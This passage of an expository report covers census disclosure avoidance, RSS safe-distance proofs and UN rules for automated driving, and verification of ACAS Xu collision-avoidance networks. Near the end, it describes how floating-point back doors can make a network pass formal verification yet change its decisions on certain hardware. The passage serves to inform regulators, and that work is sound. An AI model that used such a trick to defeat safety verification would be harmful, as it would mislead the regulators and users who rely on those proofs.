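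The Data Foundation's *Department of Commerce’s Order on Disclosure Avoidance (DAO 216-26)* (2026) takes no position on whether the order should stand, but it explains the appeal of the older methods. A coarsened figure is true but less detailed, and a suppressed one is absent. In both cases readers can see that something is missing, whereas they can't tell a noisy 5 from a real 5. In *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy*, the Census Bureau calls the order "a positive shift" and concedes that data for small areas and groups may lose detail.

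### The case against it

Coarsening also introduces error. Rounding counts to the nearest ten puts them off by 2.5 on average, compared with about 1 for Laplace noise with $\varepsilon = 1$. Rounding also sets no limit on what an attacker can learn. If Ann's neighbour knows of 14 other people over 85 in the village, the neighbour can conclude from a published "20" instead of "10" that Ann is over 85 too. *Explaining Department Administrative Order “Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products”* (2026), by the Association of Public Data Users, says that the order does not guarantee more accurate data and that modern methods are often more accurate than rounding.

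Grouping can fail too, as Dwork (2026), in *An American privacy emergency*, argues with an example about breweries. Many other researchers cosigned the post. Suppose a county has two towns, North Bend and South Bend, each with one brewery and one bottling company. The Bureau never publishes a figure for one firm, only these totals (the numbers are invented):

- The two breweries employ 32 people.
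- The two firms in South Bend employ 28.
- The two publicly owned firms, which are North Bend's brewery and South Bend's bottler, employ 20.

The first and last totals together count North Bend's brewery twice and each South Bend firm once. The brewery therefore has

$$\frac{32 + 20 - 28}{2} = 12$$

employees. This is a reconstruction attack small enough to do by hand, and every published figure in it is coarse and exactly true.

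Suppression has a similar weakness. If a table shows ten residents, seven of them men, readers can work out the number of women even if that figure is left blank. To prevent this, the Bureau would have to remove more figures, sometimes in other tables, and North Carolina's budget office warns of "cascading data gaps" (NC OSBM, 2026). Small places would lose the most data, and APDU points out that 33 counties in Kansas have fewer than 4,000 inhabitants each.

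Dwork also objects to the order's motive and procedure. The post calls the order political and quotes a think tank founded by Russell Vought, the White House budget director, which complained that differential privacy would make it impossible to determine individuals' citizenship status from the census. Title 13 requires the Census Bureau to conceal such facts about individuals. The department issued the order without a public comment period, and Senator Elizabeth Warren has questioned whether it had enough technical evidence, according to Brookings' *What's the noise?*.

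### What the Bureau said in August, and what has happened since

On 2 August 2026 the Bureau's acting director, George Cook, and a deputy director, Michael Lachanski, answered statisticians' questions in Boston. Cook described the order as "a fairly blunt statement" that the Bureau will publish more or less what it collects. They said that the Bureau would not discontinue any products and that its interpretation of Title 13 had not changed. Michael Hawes, the Bureau statistician who chaired the session, said "there will be consequences" and called them unavoidable.

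Jarosz, Lee and Dick (2026), in *How Will Methodology Restrictions Affect Demographic and Economic Data?*, report that the officials supported the rationale with anecdotes but no robust research. The officials cautioned that the last redistricting file without noise dates from 1980. It had less detail on race, no count of people of voting age, and block-level data only for some areas. Abowd told NPR that most political mapmakers would probably find coarsened redistricting data unusable.

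The first visible effect was a delay to the one-year estimates from the American Community Survey, a large annual survey of people and housing. The estimates normally appear in September, but on 4 August the Census Bureau (2026) said that it had no release date for them while it looked for methods that complied with the order. The Census Project (2026), a coalition of data users, protested in a letter whose signatories included the American Statistical Association. The estimates came out on 29 October, as CTData's *The Census Bureau Has Implemented a New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) reports, so the delay was shorter than many had feared.

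They are also a fairly easy test, because the main tables cover only areas with at least 65,000 people and a supplementary set goes down to 20,000, according to the Census Bureau's release notice (2026). The survey's five-year estimates cover much smaller places. In December the Census Bureau (2026) was working to publish the next set of these in January 2027. Four of that set's five years of data will still have the old protection, and the first set entirely under the new rules will cover the five years to 2029.

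Most economic indicators already rely on suppression and will hardly change under the ban. Statistics that follow workers and employers will keep their noise for now, because agreements with about a dozen states require it. Bureau employees may still use noise in working papers that carry a disclaimer. The bureau can therefore publish figures from the same confidential records with or without differential privacy, depending on the kind of publication.

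The order may also affect which questions are on the census. Jarosz and colleagues report that leaked plans for 2030 cite the order as a reason to stop collecting data on race and ethnicity. *Trump officials revive a bid to alter the U.S. census* (Wang, 2026) reports that by September the administration was taking public comments on a proposal to drop those questions and gave a "reduced need" as the reason.

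### Who should decide how much risk is acceptable?

Differential privacy was easier to criticize than swapping because its users had published its privacy loss and its effect on accuracy. Anyone could quote the $\varepsilon$ of 17.14 as proof of weak privacy and the two inhabitants recorded for Monowi as proof of bad data. Swapping had also put errors into the census for three decades, but its rate was secret and it had no $\varepsilon$, so critics had much less to quote. Coarsening now has the same advantage. Hart's list of unanswered questions includes what will replace formal privacy accounting as a way of assessing risk. A regulator who compares a proved guarantee with an older method should ask for the same evidence about both, including at least the result of a serious attack on each.

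The other difficulty is that a proof does not determine the value of its own parameter. Hart argues that the Bureau long presented the choice of $\varepsilon$ as a technical matter when it was a decision about how much risk people should bear. The American Statistical Association has likewise called the size of the privacy budget "both a policy and social question". The Bureau published test data and listened to users, but a committee of its own officials made the final choice, which made it easier for opponents to portray the number as imposed by experts.

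The order does not fix this, because it sets neither a maximum risk nor a minimum accuracy. Elected officials and their appointees can legitimately prefer accuracy to detail, and the Data Foundation reads the order mainly as that choice. But the order also picks techniques, which several speakers in Boston said was a job for the agency's experts. It would be better for accountable officials to set both limits in public, in terms such as "an attacker can detect at most 10% of people with 1% false alarms", and let statisticians use any method that meets them. If no method does, the officials would have to relax a limit openly.

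The Bureau plans to release demonstration data for the 2030 census in 2027, including a simulated version of the confidential file. Outside researchers will be able to attack the coarsened tables and check their reconstructions against the simulated originals. In the 2010 experiment, only the Bureau could check reconstructions against the originals. A new administration could revoke the order in 2029, but by then the Bureau would have little time to redesign its protections again.

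## Safe-distance proofs and collision rules for automated driving

Proofs about driving also contain numbers that somebody has to choose, although speed, reaction time and braking strength are more familiar than $\varepsilon$. The best-known example comes from Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed driving rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) and proved that cars would never collide if all of them followed the rules. They wanted a proof partly because demonstrating safety by driving could take billions of miles and would have to restart whenever the software changed.

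No rule can keep a car out of every crash. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway has nowhere to go if the car beside it swerves into it. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) therefore requires only that the car never cause a crash. This requirement is based on the legal duty to take reasonable care not to harm others, which RSS turns into formulas for keeping a distance, cutting in, giving way and driving where visibility is poor. A car must also avoid a crash that somebody else is causing, if it can do so without causing another.

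### The minimum following distance

Suppose one car follows another along a single lane. In the worst case, the lead car brakes as hard as it can, while the follower goes on accelerating until it reacts and then brakes fairly gently. The follower needs a gap of at least

$$d_{\min} = v_r\,\rho + \tfrac12 a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2\,b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2\,b_{\max}},$$

or zero if the result is negative. Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, $\rho$ is the follower's response time and $a$ its greatest acceleration. The follower brakes by at least $b_{\min}$ and the lead car by at most $b_{\max}$. The first two terms are the distance the follower covers before it reacts, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the lead car's braking distance.

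Take two cars at 30 m/s (108 km/h), a response time of 1 s, acceleration of 2 m/s², own braking of at least 4 m/s² and lead-car braking of at most 8 m/s². Then

$$d_{\min} = 30 + 1 + \frac{32^2}{8} - \frac{30^2}{16} = 102.75 \text{ m}.$$

If the lead car can actually brake at 10 m/s², it stops in 45 m instead of 56.25 m. The follower then needs a gap of 114 m, so the proved distance is 11.25 m too short. In the worst case, the follower hits the stationary car at about 34 km/h.

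A wrong assumption about the lead car does not always cause a crash, because the other assumptions are cautious. In this example, the follower still stops in time if it brakes at 4.4 m/s² instead of the assumed 4. If it can brake at only 3 m/s², it needs 145 m. An error of 1 m/s² about the follower's brakes therefore matters far more than an error of 2 m/s² about the lead car's, but the maker can test its own car's brakes.

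Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that the proof fails if the lead car brakes harder than assumed. Assuming a very large $b_{\max}$ would prevent this, but the follower would then have to treat every car ahead as if it were already stationary and leave 159 m. Even 103 m is a gap of 3.4 seconds, compared with 60 m under the common two-second rule. On a busy road, other drivers would keep moving into the space. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should set reasonable values, because these values define what a driver may assume about other drivers.

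### The proof by induction

Under RSS, a situation is dangerous when the gap is smaller than $d_{\min}$. During the response time that follows, the rear car may accelerate at no more than $a$. After that, it must brake at a rate of at least $b_{\min}$ until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. A stationary car may not set off until the gap is safe.

The car starts its journey with a safe gap, and two cars that touch have no gap, so the situation must become dangerous before they can collide. When it does, the gap equals $d_{\min}$, which by definition leaves enough room for the required response. The dangerous period therefore ends without a collision, with either a safe gap or a stationary car. The same argument applies to each later dangerous period of the journey.

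On roads with several lanes, RSS adds a safe sideways distance. A situation is dangerous only if the sideways and lengthwise distances are both too small, and the required response depends on which became unsafe last. A car that drifts towards its neighbour must stop drifting, and a car that comes up behind another must brake. Each nearby car limits what the self-driving car may do. Obeying the strictest limit satisfies them all, so the proof can cover one pair of cars at a time.

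As with the dose limiter in the invented pump, the proof doesn't depend on how the rest of the software makes decisions. A neural network could choose the speed, as long as something enforces the required response. But the dose limiter had an exact record of how much drug it had granted, whereas a car has to measure the gap and the other car's speed with cameras, radar or lasers, and the proof assumes these measurements are right.

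### What happens on slopes and ice

Intel, Mobileye's owner at the time, paid for an outside check of RSS. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, confirmed the distance formula for common situations but found a case it misses.

The formula compares only the positions where the two cars stop. If the follower has much better brakes than the lead car, the two can collide while still moving, even when the formula puts the follower's stopping point behind the lead car's. Suppose the lead car is an overloaded lorry that can brake at only 3 m/s², while the follower brakes at 8 m/s² and the other numbers are as before. The formula gives a negative result, so it allows a gap of zero. But the follower gains 2.5 m on the lorry during its response time and another 2.5 m before its speed falls to the lorry's, so it needs a gap of at least 5 m.

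The 2017 proof assumes that the lead car has the stronger brakes, but this condition appears in the middle of the proof, not in the stated result. An engineer who copied only the formula would miss it. Koopman and colleagues discovered the problem by simulating the cars' motion and supplied a second formula for cases where the condition doesn't hold.

Computer-checked proofs help here because a proof checker rejects any step whose conditions are missing. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used one such tool, KeYmaera X, to prove that RSS prevents collisions between a car and the one ahead. It then converted the model into Python code in a way that preserved the proof, and compared the code's behaviour in a simulator with the model. This gives good assurance about the mathematics and the code, but no assurance about conditions on real roads.

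The road affects the values in the formula. Gravity works against the brakes when a car is going downhill. If the braking figures are 4 and 8 m/s² on a flat road, a 10% slope reduces them to about 3 and 7 m/s², and the required gap grows from 103 m to 137 m. In a bend, the tyres use part of their grip to turn the car, which leaves less for braking.

Ice makes a much larger difference. Koopman and colleagues calculated the gap for two cars at 25 m/s with a half-second response time. Some of their results are below, with braking given as a multiple of $g$, the acceleration due to gravity (9.8 m/s²).

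| Lead car's braking | Follower on ice (0.05–0.1 $g$) | Follower on a poor surface (0.3–0.4 $g$) | Follower on a good surface (0.6–1.0 $g$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3–0.5 $g$ | 664 m | 68 m | 9 m |
| 0.7–1.0 $g$ | 695 m | 100 m | 41 m |
| Above 1 $g$ | 727 m | 132 m | 72 m |

Two cars on the same road can have different grip. After snow, the lead car may brake on a cleared tyre track while the follower, slightly to one side, slides on ice. A gap of 695 m would cover this case, but drivers would not accept it on a summer day.

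The values are also uncertain. The lead car may have better tyres or brakes than when it left the factory, and the follower's own brakes may be wet or overheated. Sensors can produce a run of bad readings, which filtering makes less likely but doesn't rule out. Some events break the assumptions altogether, such as a boulder stopping the lead car instantly or the lead car sliding backwards down an icy hill.

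Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had already answered part of this objection when they wrote that the parameters can differ for wet roads, ice and snow. But the car then has to know which surface it is on. A weather report gives only the average for an area, while braking distance depends on the strip of road under each tyre.

Koopman and colleagues propose dividing the operational domain into many small domains, for example a flat, dry motorway at 54 to 56 mph, or a hill with patches of ice. An RSS proof covers the worst case within each domain. The remaining uncertainty is whether the car has chosen the right domain, and the car can use other evidence to choose, such as a temperature near freezing on the approach to a bridge. Koopman and colleagues decided against putting probabilities into the distance formula because that could lose much of the benefit of a proof.

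This makes the uncertainty easier to examine but doesn't reduce it. A regulator could ask for a proof for each small domain and, separately, test results showing how often the car mistakes ice for a wet road. The test results are statistical and depend on a distributional assumption, so the guarantee for the car as a whole would no longer be purely deterministic.

### IEEE 2846: a standard for assumptions

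All developers of self-driving cars have to make assumptions like these, whether or not they use RSS. In April 2022 the engineering association IEEE (2022) published a standard on such assumptions, IEEE 2846-2022. It lists common driving situations and the quantities that a developer's safety model must limit in each. When a car follows another, the quantity is the lead car's braking. When a car passes a pedestrian on a crossing, the quantities include the pedestrian's speed, change of direction and response time.

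The standard lets developers choose the numbers. For example, it requires a value for $b_{\max}$ but doesn't specify whether that should be 8 or 10 m/s². According to IEEE (2022), a presentation about the standard, the list of situations is not exhaustive and the suggested checking methods have no pass or fail criteria.

Developers must consider behaviour that is "reasonably foreseeable", which the standard defines broadly as "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". Braking at 10 m/s² on a dry road probably meets this definition, so a developer who assumed a maximum of 8 m/s² would need good evidence. For pedestrians, the working group's review of 30 documents found average walking speeds of about 1.5 m/s and a maximum running speed of 12.4 m/s, roughly that of a world-class sprinter. A pedestrian 5 m from the car's path would reach it in 3.3 seconds at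 the walking speed and 0.4 seconds at the running speed, so a car that always allowed for the maximum would have to pass every pavement very slowly.

The presentation reports only two such assumptions in existing regulations. One comes from a German rule that lets developers assume vehicles ahead brake at no more than 10 m/s². In the worked example, a car designed using this figure has to stay 114 m behind the vehicle ahead.

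According to IEEE (2025), a companion document, IEEE 3321-2024, gives guidance on how to choose the numbers for a particular situation, update them as the situation develops and validate them against a performance target. It is a recommended practice, which also leaves the decision to the developer.

IEEE's *WG*, the page of the working group behind these documents, states that the 2022 standard "does not guarantee the safety of the overall system in all scenarios" and that errors in perception and prediction are outside its scope. A car that mistakes a gap of 80 m for one of 103 m could therefore still comply. IEEE 2846a, an amendment completed in 2025, keeps both limits. Following the recommended practice does not guarantee the system's safety either.

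The standard is most useful to a regulator as a list of questions. An inspector can ask for the value of each assumption, the data behind it and the roads it applies to. Two compliant developers may give very different answers, so a regulator would learn little about how safely either car drives from a certificate of compliance that omits the values.

### The cut-in rule in UN Regulation 157

A regulation can also set numerical limits itself. UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer, accelerate and brake for long periods without driver input. According to United Nations (2020), it took effect in January 2021 and has 57 parties. *UN Regulation No. 157* (United Nations, 2023) limits the systems to roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic. A 2023 amendment raised the original speed limit of 60 km/h to 130 km/h.

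The regulation requires the system to avoid a collision with a vehicle that cuts in from another lane, under three conditions. The other vehicle must be slower and keep a constant speed. Its sideways movement must have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds before its front tyre is 30 cm over the lane marking. And at that moment, the time to collision must satisfy

$$\text{TTC} > \frac{v_{\text{rel}}}{2 \cdot 6\ \text{m/s}^2} + 0.35\ \text{s},$$

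where $v_{\text{rel}}$ is the difference in speed. The time to collision is the gap divided by this difference.

The formula comes from the same physics as RSS. A car closing at $v_{\text{rel}}$ and braking at 6 m/s² needs $v_{\text{rel}}^2/12$ metres to match the other vehicle's speed. Dividing this distance by $v_{\text{rel}}$ gives the first term, and the second term allows 0.35 seconds before full braking.

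| Difference in speed | Time to collision above which the duty applies | Corresponding gap |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s (18 km/h) | 0.77 s | 3.8 m |
| 10 m/s (36 km/h) | 1.18 s | 11.8 m |
| 20 m/s (72 km/h) | 2.02 s | 40.3 m |

This is a conditional guarantee written as a legal duty. A test laboratory can check it by steering a dummy vehicle into the lane at a known speed and distance. The maker knows exactly what its system must handle, and investigators can compare a real crash with the three conditions if they have the recorded data.

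This duty does not apply if another driver cuts in with only 1.1 seconds to spare at a speed difference of 10 m/s, or cuts in and then brakes. But the system still has a general duty not to cause collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable", and to avoid any collision that it can safely avoid without causing another. In this respect the regulation is better than a theorem, which guarantees nothing once its assumptions fail, but somebody then has to judge what was preventable. An annex gives models of a competent and careful driver as guidance.

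For ordinary following, the regulation uses a simpler rule than RSS. In the original text, which Lexploria reproduces, the minimum distance is the car's speed multiplied by a set time, which at 60 km/h is 1.6 seconds and gives 27 m. The worked example's assumptions would require 44 m at that speed, but only 29 m if the follower can brake at 6 m/s² instead of 4. The legal distance is easy to check, but the formula doesn't show how much its safety depends on good brakes and a dry road.

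### Safety cases in the new UN rules

The newest UN rules contain far fewer fixed numbers. On 24 June 2026 a UN forum approved a regulation and a parallel technical regulation for systems that do all of the driving, including those in cars without a steering wheel. *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026) identifies them as UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26.

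The UN Regulation and the Global Technical Regulation (GTR) both require an automated driving system to be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the maker must show this with a safety case that an authority can review, instead of passing fixed test procedures. The evidence comes from simulation, test tracks and real roads. Sandhu and colleagues write that makers also need an audited safety management system, must report crashes and other critical events after sale, and may not let a car's software change its driving behaviour by learning on the road. This last condition helps keep the running system the same as the approved one.

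Regulation 185 was not yet in force in early December 2026. United Nations (2026) notified countries of the draft on 30 July and gave them six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them object, it will take effect at the end of January 2027 and bind the countries that apply it. Those countries will recognise each other's approvals, so a poor review of a safety case in one country could let the vehicle into many others. The United States, Canada and China belong to a different agreement and have to put the technical regulation into their own law before it binds anyone there.

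An RSS proof could support one claim in such a safety case, that the car does not run into the vehicle ahead. As with the pump, each assumption would need its own evidence: brake tests for $b_{\min}$, records of real traffic for $b_{\max}$, and sensor tests for the measured gap. The reviewer could reject 8 m/s² as too optimistic without disputing the theorem.

It is less clear how reviewers should judge the top claim. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) records a United Kingdom proposal from May 2026 for guidance that makers should explain how they determine the level of a competent and careful driver, and that they may use different approaches. One maker might compare its car with a mathematical model of a driver and another with a list of good driving behaviours, so the same near miss could count as acceptable for one car and not for the other. In the autumn,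 according to GlobalAutoRegs, the United Kingdom pointed out that some requirements in Regulation 185 have no matching assessment provisions, and vice versa. Countries have set up a workshop on how to apply the rules, which first met on 15 October. A guidance document that covers the structure of safety cases went to the UN forum's November session.

Japan also pointed out in October 2026 that some new systems use a single AI model for the whole driving task, from camera images to decisions, and that investigators may be unable to reconstruct why such a model acted as it did. Japan suggested examining whether these systems need their own requirements. One option would be a separate RSS checker that can override the model, because its proof would hold whatever the model's output. But the checker would need its own measurements of the gap and the other car's speed. If it took them from the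 same AI model, it would also miss any car the model failed to detect.

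## Neural networks for aircraft collision avoidance

A separate RSS checker could keep a car at a safe distance without anyone proving anything about the AI model that drives it. Researchers have also tried to prove properties of neural networks themselves, and many have used ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft, as a test case. ACAS Xu uses the position, heading and speed of a nearby aircraft (the intruder) to recommend one of five actions: no turn, a weak left or right turn (1.5 degrees per second), or a strong left or right turn (3 degrees per second).

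The designers computed the best action in advance for a huge number of situations and stored the results in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware. An early prototype replaced the table with 45 small neural networks of 300 neurons each, which together need less than 3 megabytes. The system chooses a network based on its previous recommendation and the time left until the two aircraft reach the same altitude. Each network also produces outputs for all the situations between the table's entries. Engineers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but only a proof could cover the situations that the simulations missed.

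### How a solver proves a property

Each neuron in these networks is a ReLU, which computes a weighted sum $s$ of its inputs and outputs $\max(0, s)$. To prove a property, a solver searches for an input that violates it. If the solver shows that no such input exists, the property holds for every input in the given range.

Take a network with one input $x$ between −1 and 1, two neurons and one output:

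$$h_1 = \max(0, x), \qquad h_2 = \max(0, -x), \qquad y = h_1 + h_2 .$$

The claim is that $y$ never exceeds 1. Each neuron outputs at most 1, so a quick estimate gives $y \le 2$. This bound is too weak because the two neurons cannot both output 1 for the same input. The solver therefore splits the problem into cases. If $x \ge 0$, then $h_1 = x$ and $h_2 = 0$, so $y = x$ and a violation would need $x > 1$. If $x < 0$, then $y = -x$ and a violation would need $x < -1$. Both are outside the input range, which proves the claim. If the claim had been $y \le 0.9$, the first case would have produced a counterexample such as $x = 0.95$, which anyone can check by running the network.

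Each case involves only linear equations and inequalities, which computers solve quickly. The difficulty is the number of cases, which can reach $2^{300}$, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$, for a network with 300 neurons.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved that the problem is NP-complete. They showed how to turn a type of logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle is a list of clauses such as "$a$ or $b$ or $c$", and the question is whether some choice of true (1) and false (0) satisfies them all. For each clause, the network computes

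$$1 - \max(0,\; 1 - a - b - c),$$

which is 1 if at least one of the three is true and 0 otherwise. The sum over $n$ clauses is $n$ only if every clause is satisfied. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore solve all such puzzles quickly, along with thousands of other problems for which most computer scientists believe no fast general method exists.

This is a worst-case result, and real networks can be much easier. The Reluplex solver delays splitting by letting some neurons have temporarily inconsistent values and repairing them one at a time. It splits on a neuron only after repairing it five times. It also keeps narrowing the range of values each neuron can take. After splits on about a tenth of the neurons, these ranges often made it unnecessary to split on the rest.

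### The results of 2017

Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, some on a single network and some on nearly all of them.

| Property, simplified | Networks | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No turn" scores well if the intruder is distant and much slower | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
| In similar conditions, "no turn" is never the worst action | 36 | Proved for 1, refuted for 35 | 23 hours |
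| The network recommends a turn if the intruder is directly ahead (two properties) | 42 each | Proved for all | 11 hours |
| It recommends "strong right" if the intruder is near and approaching from the left | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| It never recommends a strong turn if the vertical separation is large | 1 | No answer | – |
| With large vertical separation, it follows "weak left" only with "weak left" or "no turn" | 1 | Refuted | 11 hours |
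| Three other properties of a single network | 1 each | Proved | 83 hours |

The solver refuted the "weak left" property by finding an input where the network's output differed from the original table. Simulations had already shown signs of this fault, and the developers planned to retrain the network. The other refuted property failed on 35 networks, but the developers decided that this behaviour was acceptable after all, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous recommendation.

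That may well be the right decision, but they dropped a requirement after the system had failed it. A regulator should ask for the list of properties before the maker runs the solver, and have somebody independent approve any later change.

### What verifiers can do in 2026

Researchers compare verifiers in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three verifiers answered all 186 questions about the ACAS Xu networks within the limit of 116 seconds per question, proving 139 properties and refuting 47. In 2017, checking a single property on one network took up to 50 hours.

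Verifiers can also handle much larger networks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, proved all 18 properties in a set about an image classifier with 138 million parameters, including some properties that allowed small changes to every pixel. But it answered only 38 of 60 questions in a set the organisers included because it was difficult, and no verifier proved any of the 45 properties of a group of traffic sign classifiers. A network's size alone is therefore a poor predictor of whether a proof is feasible. Even the largest of these networks is far smaller than a modern language model.

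The guarantee depends on the verifier being correct, and verifiers make mistakes. In the main competition, eight of the 13 entrants gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN had one such answer, NeuralSAT had 94, and Agate had 955, partly because of a last-minute bug in how it wrote out counterexamples. Vibecheck came second and had none. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent.

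These counts may miss some false proofs. The organisers usually do not know the right answer, so they accept a proof unless another entrant finds a valid counterexample. A verifier called ACT reported proofs for all 200 questions about two transformer image classifiers, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. ACT may be better at these questions, but it received ten penalties on others, and the scores do not show whether its extra proofs are correct. The organisers eventually want verifiers to output proofs that a separate program can check, which would be more useful to a regulator than extra speed.

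### Safe answers, unsafe flights

Each property in the 2017 paper concerns a single output from one network. In flight, the system makes a new recommendation every second, may switch to another network each time, and receives inputs that depend on the turns it has already recommended. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) examined whether the whole system prevents collisions.

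The setup made the task easy. Sensors were perfect, the system's own aircraft turned at once, and the intruder flew straight at a constant speed. The two aircraft started more than 60,760 feet (18.5 km) apart. The system counted as failing if they came within 500 feet (150 m) horizontally at the same altitude.

Bak and Tran started from the failures and worked backwards. They rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid, which divided all possible failures into about 1.27 million groups. For each group, they calculated where the aircraft must have been one second earlier and ran the networks to see whether they would have given the command that led to the failure. They repeated this step until no earlier position was possible or they reached a permitted starting position. When they reached a starting position, they replayed the encounter on the original system, without rounding.

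Finding an encounter in which the original system failed usually took less than a minute. In one case, the aircraft was already moving clear of an intruder's path when the system turned it back into that path. In another, the recommendation changed from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the failure. At that moment the intruder's direction passed straight behind the aircraft, so the angle's value jumped from −180 to 180 degrees. Bak and Tran think this jump is probably the root cause.

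The theorems from 2017 still hold, but their specification covered only individual recommendations, and whether aircraft collide depends on the whole flight. A network can correctly recommend a turn whenever an intruder is directly ahead, and the sequence of turns can still end in a collision.

Because the assumptions were so favourable, the failures are strong evidence against the prototype, but the same assumptions weaken any proof of safety. Bak and Tran proved that a version of the system that rounds its inputs is safe under these assumptions, provided that the aircraft using it flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second (about 1,100 to 1,300 km/h). The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took 32 minutes. They found a failure in the original system at 964 feet per second, slightly below that range.

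The proof also covers the aircraft's positions only at one-second intervals. Two aircraft approaching head-on at 1,200 feet per second each would cross the 1,000-foot danger zone in less than half a second, so they could pass through it within one interval. Bak and Tran note that existing methods could extend the analysis to continuous time.

Random simulation did much worse at finding these failures. When the aircraft started at different altitudes, a batch of 1.5 million simulations found 0.07 failures on average, so most batches found none. In the failures found across 150 million of these simulations, the own aircraft flew no faster than 343 feet per second. A regulator who saw only the simulations might have concluded that only slow aircraft were at risk.

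### Proofs about numbers that computers do not use

The theorems treat the numbers in a network as exact, but computers round them. In single precision, a common format, the calculation $(2^{24} + 1) - 2^{24}$ gives 0, because the format rounds $2^{24} + 1$ to $2^{24}$. Double precision gives 1. The order of additions can also change a result, and some hardware adds numbers in a different order from one run to the next.

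Rounding errors can make a verifier give wrong answers. Katz and colleagues acknowledged that Reluplex used rounded arithmetic for speed, and that their safeguards increased confidence in its answers but did not guarantee them. Jia and Rinard's *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) showed how an attacker can construct images that exploit such errors.

A verifier with perfect arithmetic would not solve the problem, as Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, point out. Its theorem would still be about the exact network, while the aircraft runs the rounded one. They built networks with back doors that open only on certain hardware or software. In a much simplified version, an attacker adds this term to one of the network's outputs:

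$$K\,(1 - w), \qquad\text{where } w = (2^{24} + 1) - 2^{24} .$$

In exact arithmetic $w$ is 1 and the term disappears, so it has no effect on a correct proof. But in single precision $w$ is 0 and the network adds $K$, which the attacker can make large enough to change the decision. Back doors of this general kind caused every verifier that Szász and colleagues tested to give wrong results.

Rounding errors are a milder problem when the maker is honest, because they are usually tiny and matter only when two actions have almost the same score. A regulator could ask for a proof that the right action has the best score by a margin that exceeds the largest possible rounding error on the approved hardware. For borderline cases, the best option may be to name the hardware and software. VNN-COMP now checks counterexamples with one fixed version of a program, and its organisers concede that another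 version might classify some of them differently.

Another option is to round the network's inputs, as Bak and Tran did. This leaves a finite number of possible input combinations, so the maker can run the network on every one, using the same type of computer that the aircraft will carry. This works only for networks with few inputs, such as those in ACAS Xu, and not for networks that process camera images.

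### What EASA asks for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies aircraft designs in the EU. Its concept paper on machine learning covers systems that assist people (Level 1) or work in a team with them (Level 2). EASA asks applicants to define the operational domain, to show that their data are accurate and represent all of it, and to keep the test data separate from the training data. Applicants must also give quantifiable generalisation bounds, which limit how much worse a network may perform in use than on the data its makers had. EASA accepts formal methods as one way to show that a network is stable and robust. Applicants also have to assess how differences between the development computer and the one on board could affect the network. This assessment would cover the rounding problem.

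EASA worked out many of these ideas with companies. Its 2020 and 2021 reports with Daedalean, a Swiss firm, used as examples camera systems that detect runways and other aircraft. A 2023 report with Collins Aerospace, an American equipment maker, covered formal methods. Collins has also given VNN-COMP three networks that estimate how much longer a mechanical part will last. One property to prove is that the estimate stays nearly the same when some sensor readings are slightly off. In 2026 seven verifiers resolved all 62 questions about these networks, proving 45 properties and refuting 17. Estimates like these suit such proofs because, unlike a turn command, they do not change the network's next input.

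### A generalisation bound in numbers

Suppose a maker draws $n$ situations at random and finds that the network chooses the wrong action in a share $\hat{R}$ of them. Let $R$ be the share of wrong actions in actual use. If $b$ is the number of bits that the maker chose with the help of these same situations, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$

$$R \;\le\; \hat{R} + \sqrt{\frac{b \ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

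For a test set that played no part in training, $b = 0$. For the training data, $b$ counts the bits in all the network's parameters. One ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 parameters of 32 bits each, so $b$ is about 416,000. The table shows how much the formula adds to the measured error rate, with 95% confidence.

| Situations ($n$) | Separate test set | Training data |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12 percentage points | More than 100 |
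| 10,000 | 1.2 | More than 100 |
| 1 million | 0.12 | 38 |
| 100 million | 0.012 | 3.8 |

An error rate can't exceed 100%, so the bound is uninformative once the added term reaches 100 percentage points. This happens when the network has more than about 2.9 bits of parameters per training example. The classifier with 138 million parameters would need over 1.5 billion training images for the bound to be informative, and the usual training set for such classifiers has about 1.3 million. Mathematicians have found tighter bounds for some networks, but a separate test set is simpler and usually much better.

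A test set gives a weaker guarantee if the maker also uses it to choose between versions. With 10,000 test situations, picking the best of 1,000 versions raises the margin added to the measured error rate from 1.2 to 2.2 percentage points. A regulator should therefore ask how many versions the maker tried on the test data.

Besides the distribution assumption, the bound requires each situation to be an independent draw. Aviation data can break both conditions. If a maker takes 100 video frames from each of 100 flights, the frames from one flight show nearly the same weather and scenery. In the worst case, the 10,000 frames count as only 100 independent draws, which raises the bound's added term from 1.2 points to 12. In collision avoidance, the network's own turns also affect which situations come next, so a sample recorded with the old table may not represent flights with the new network.

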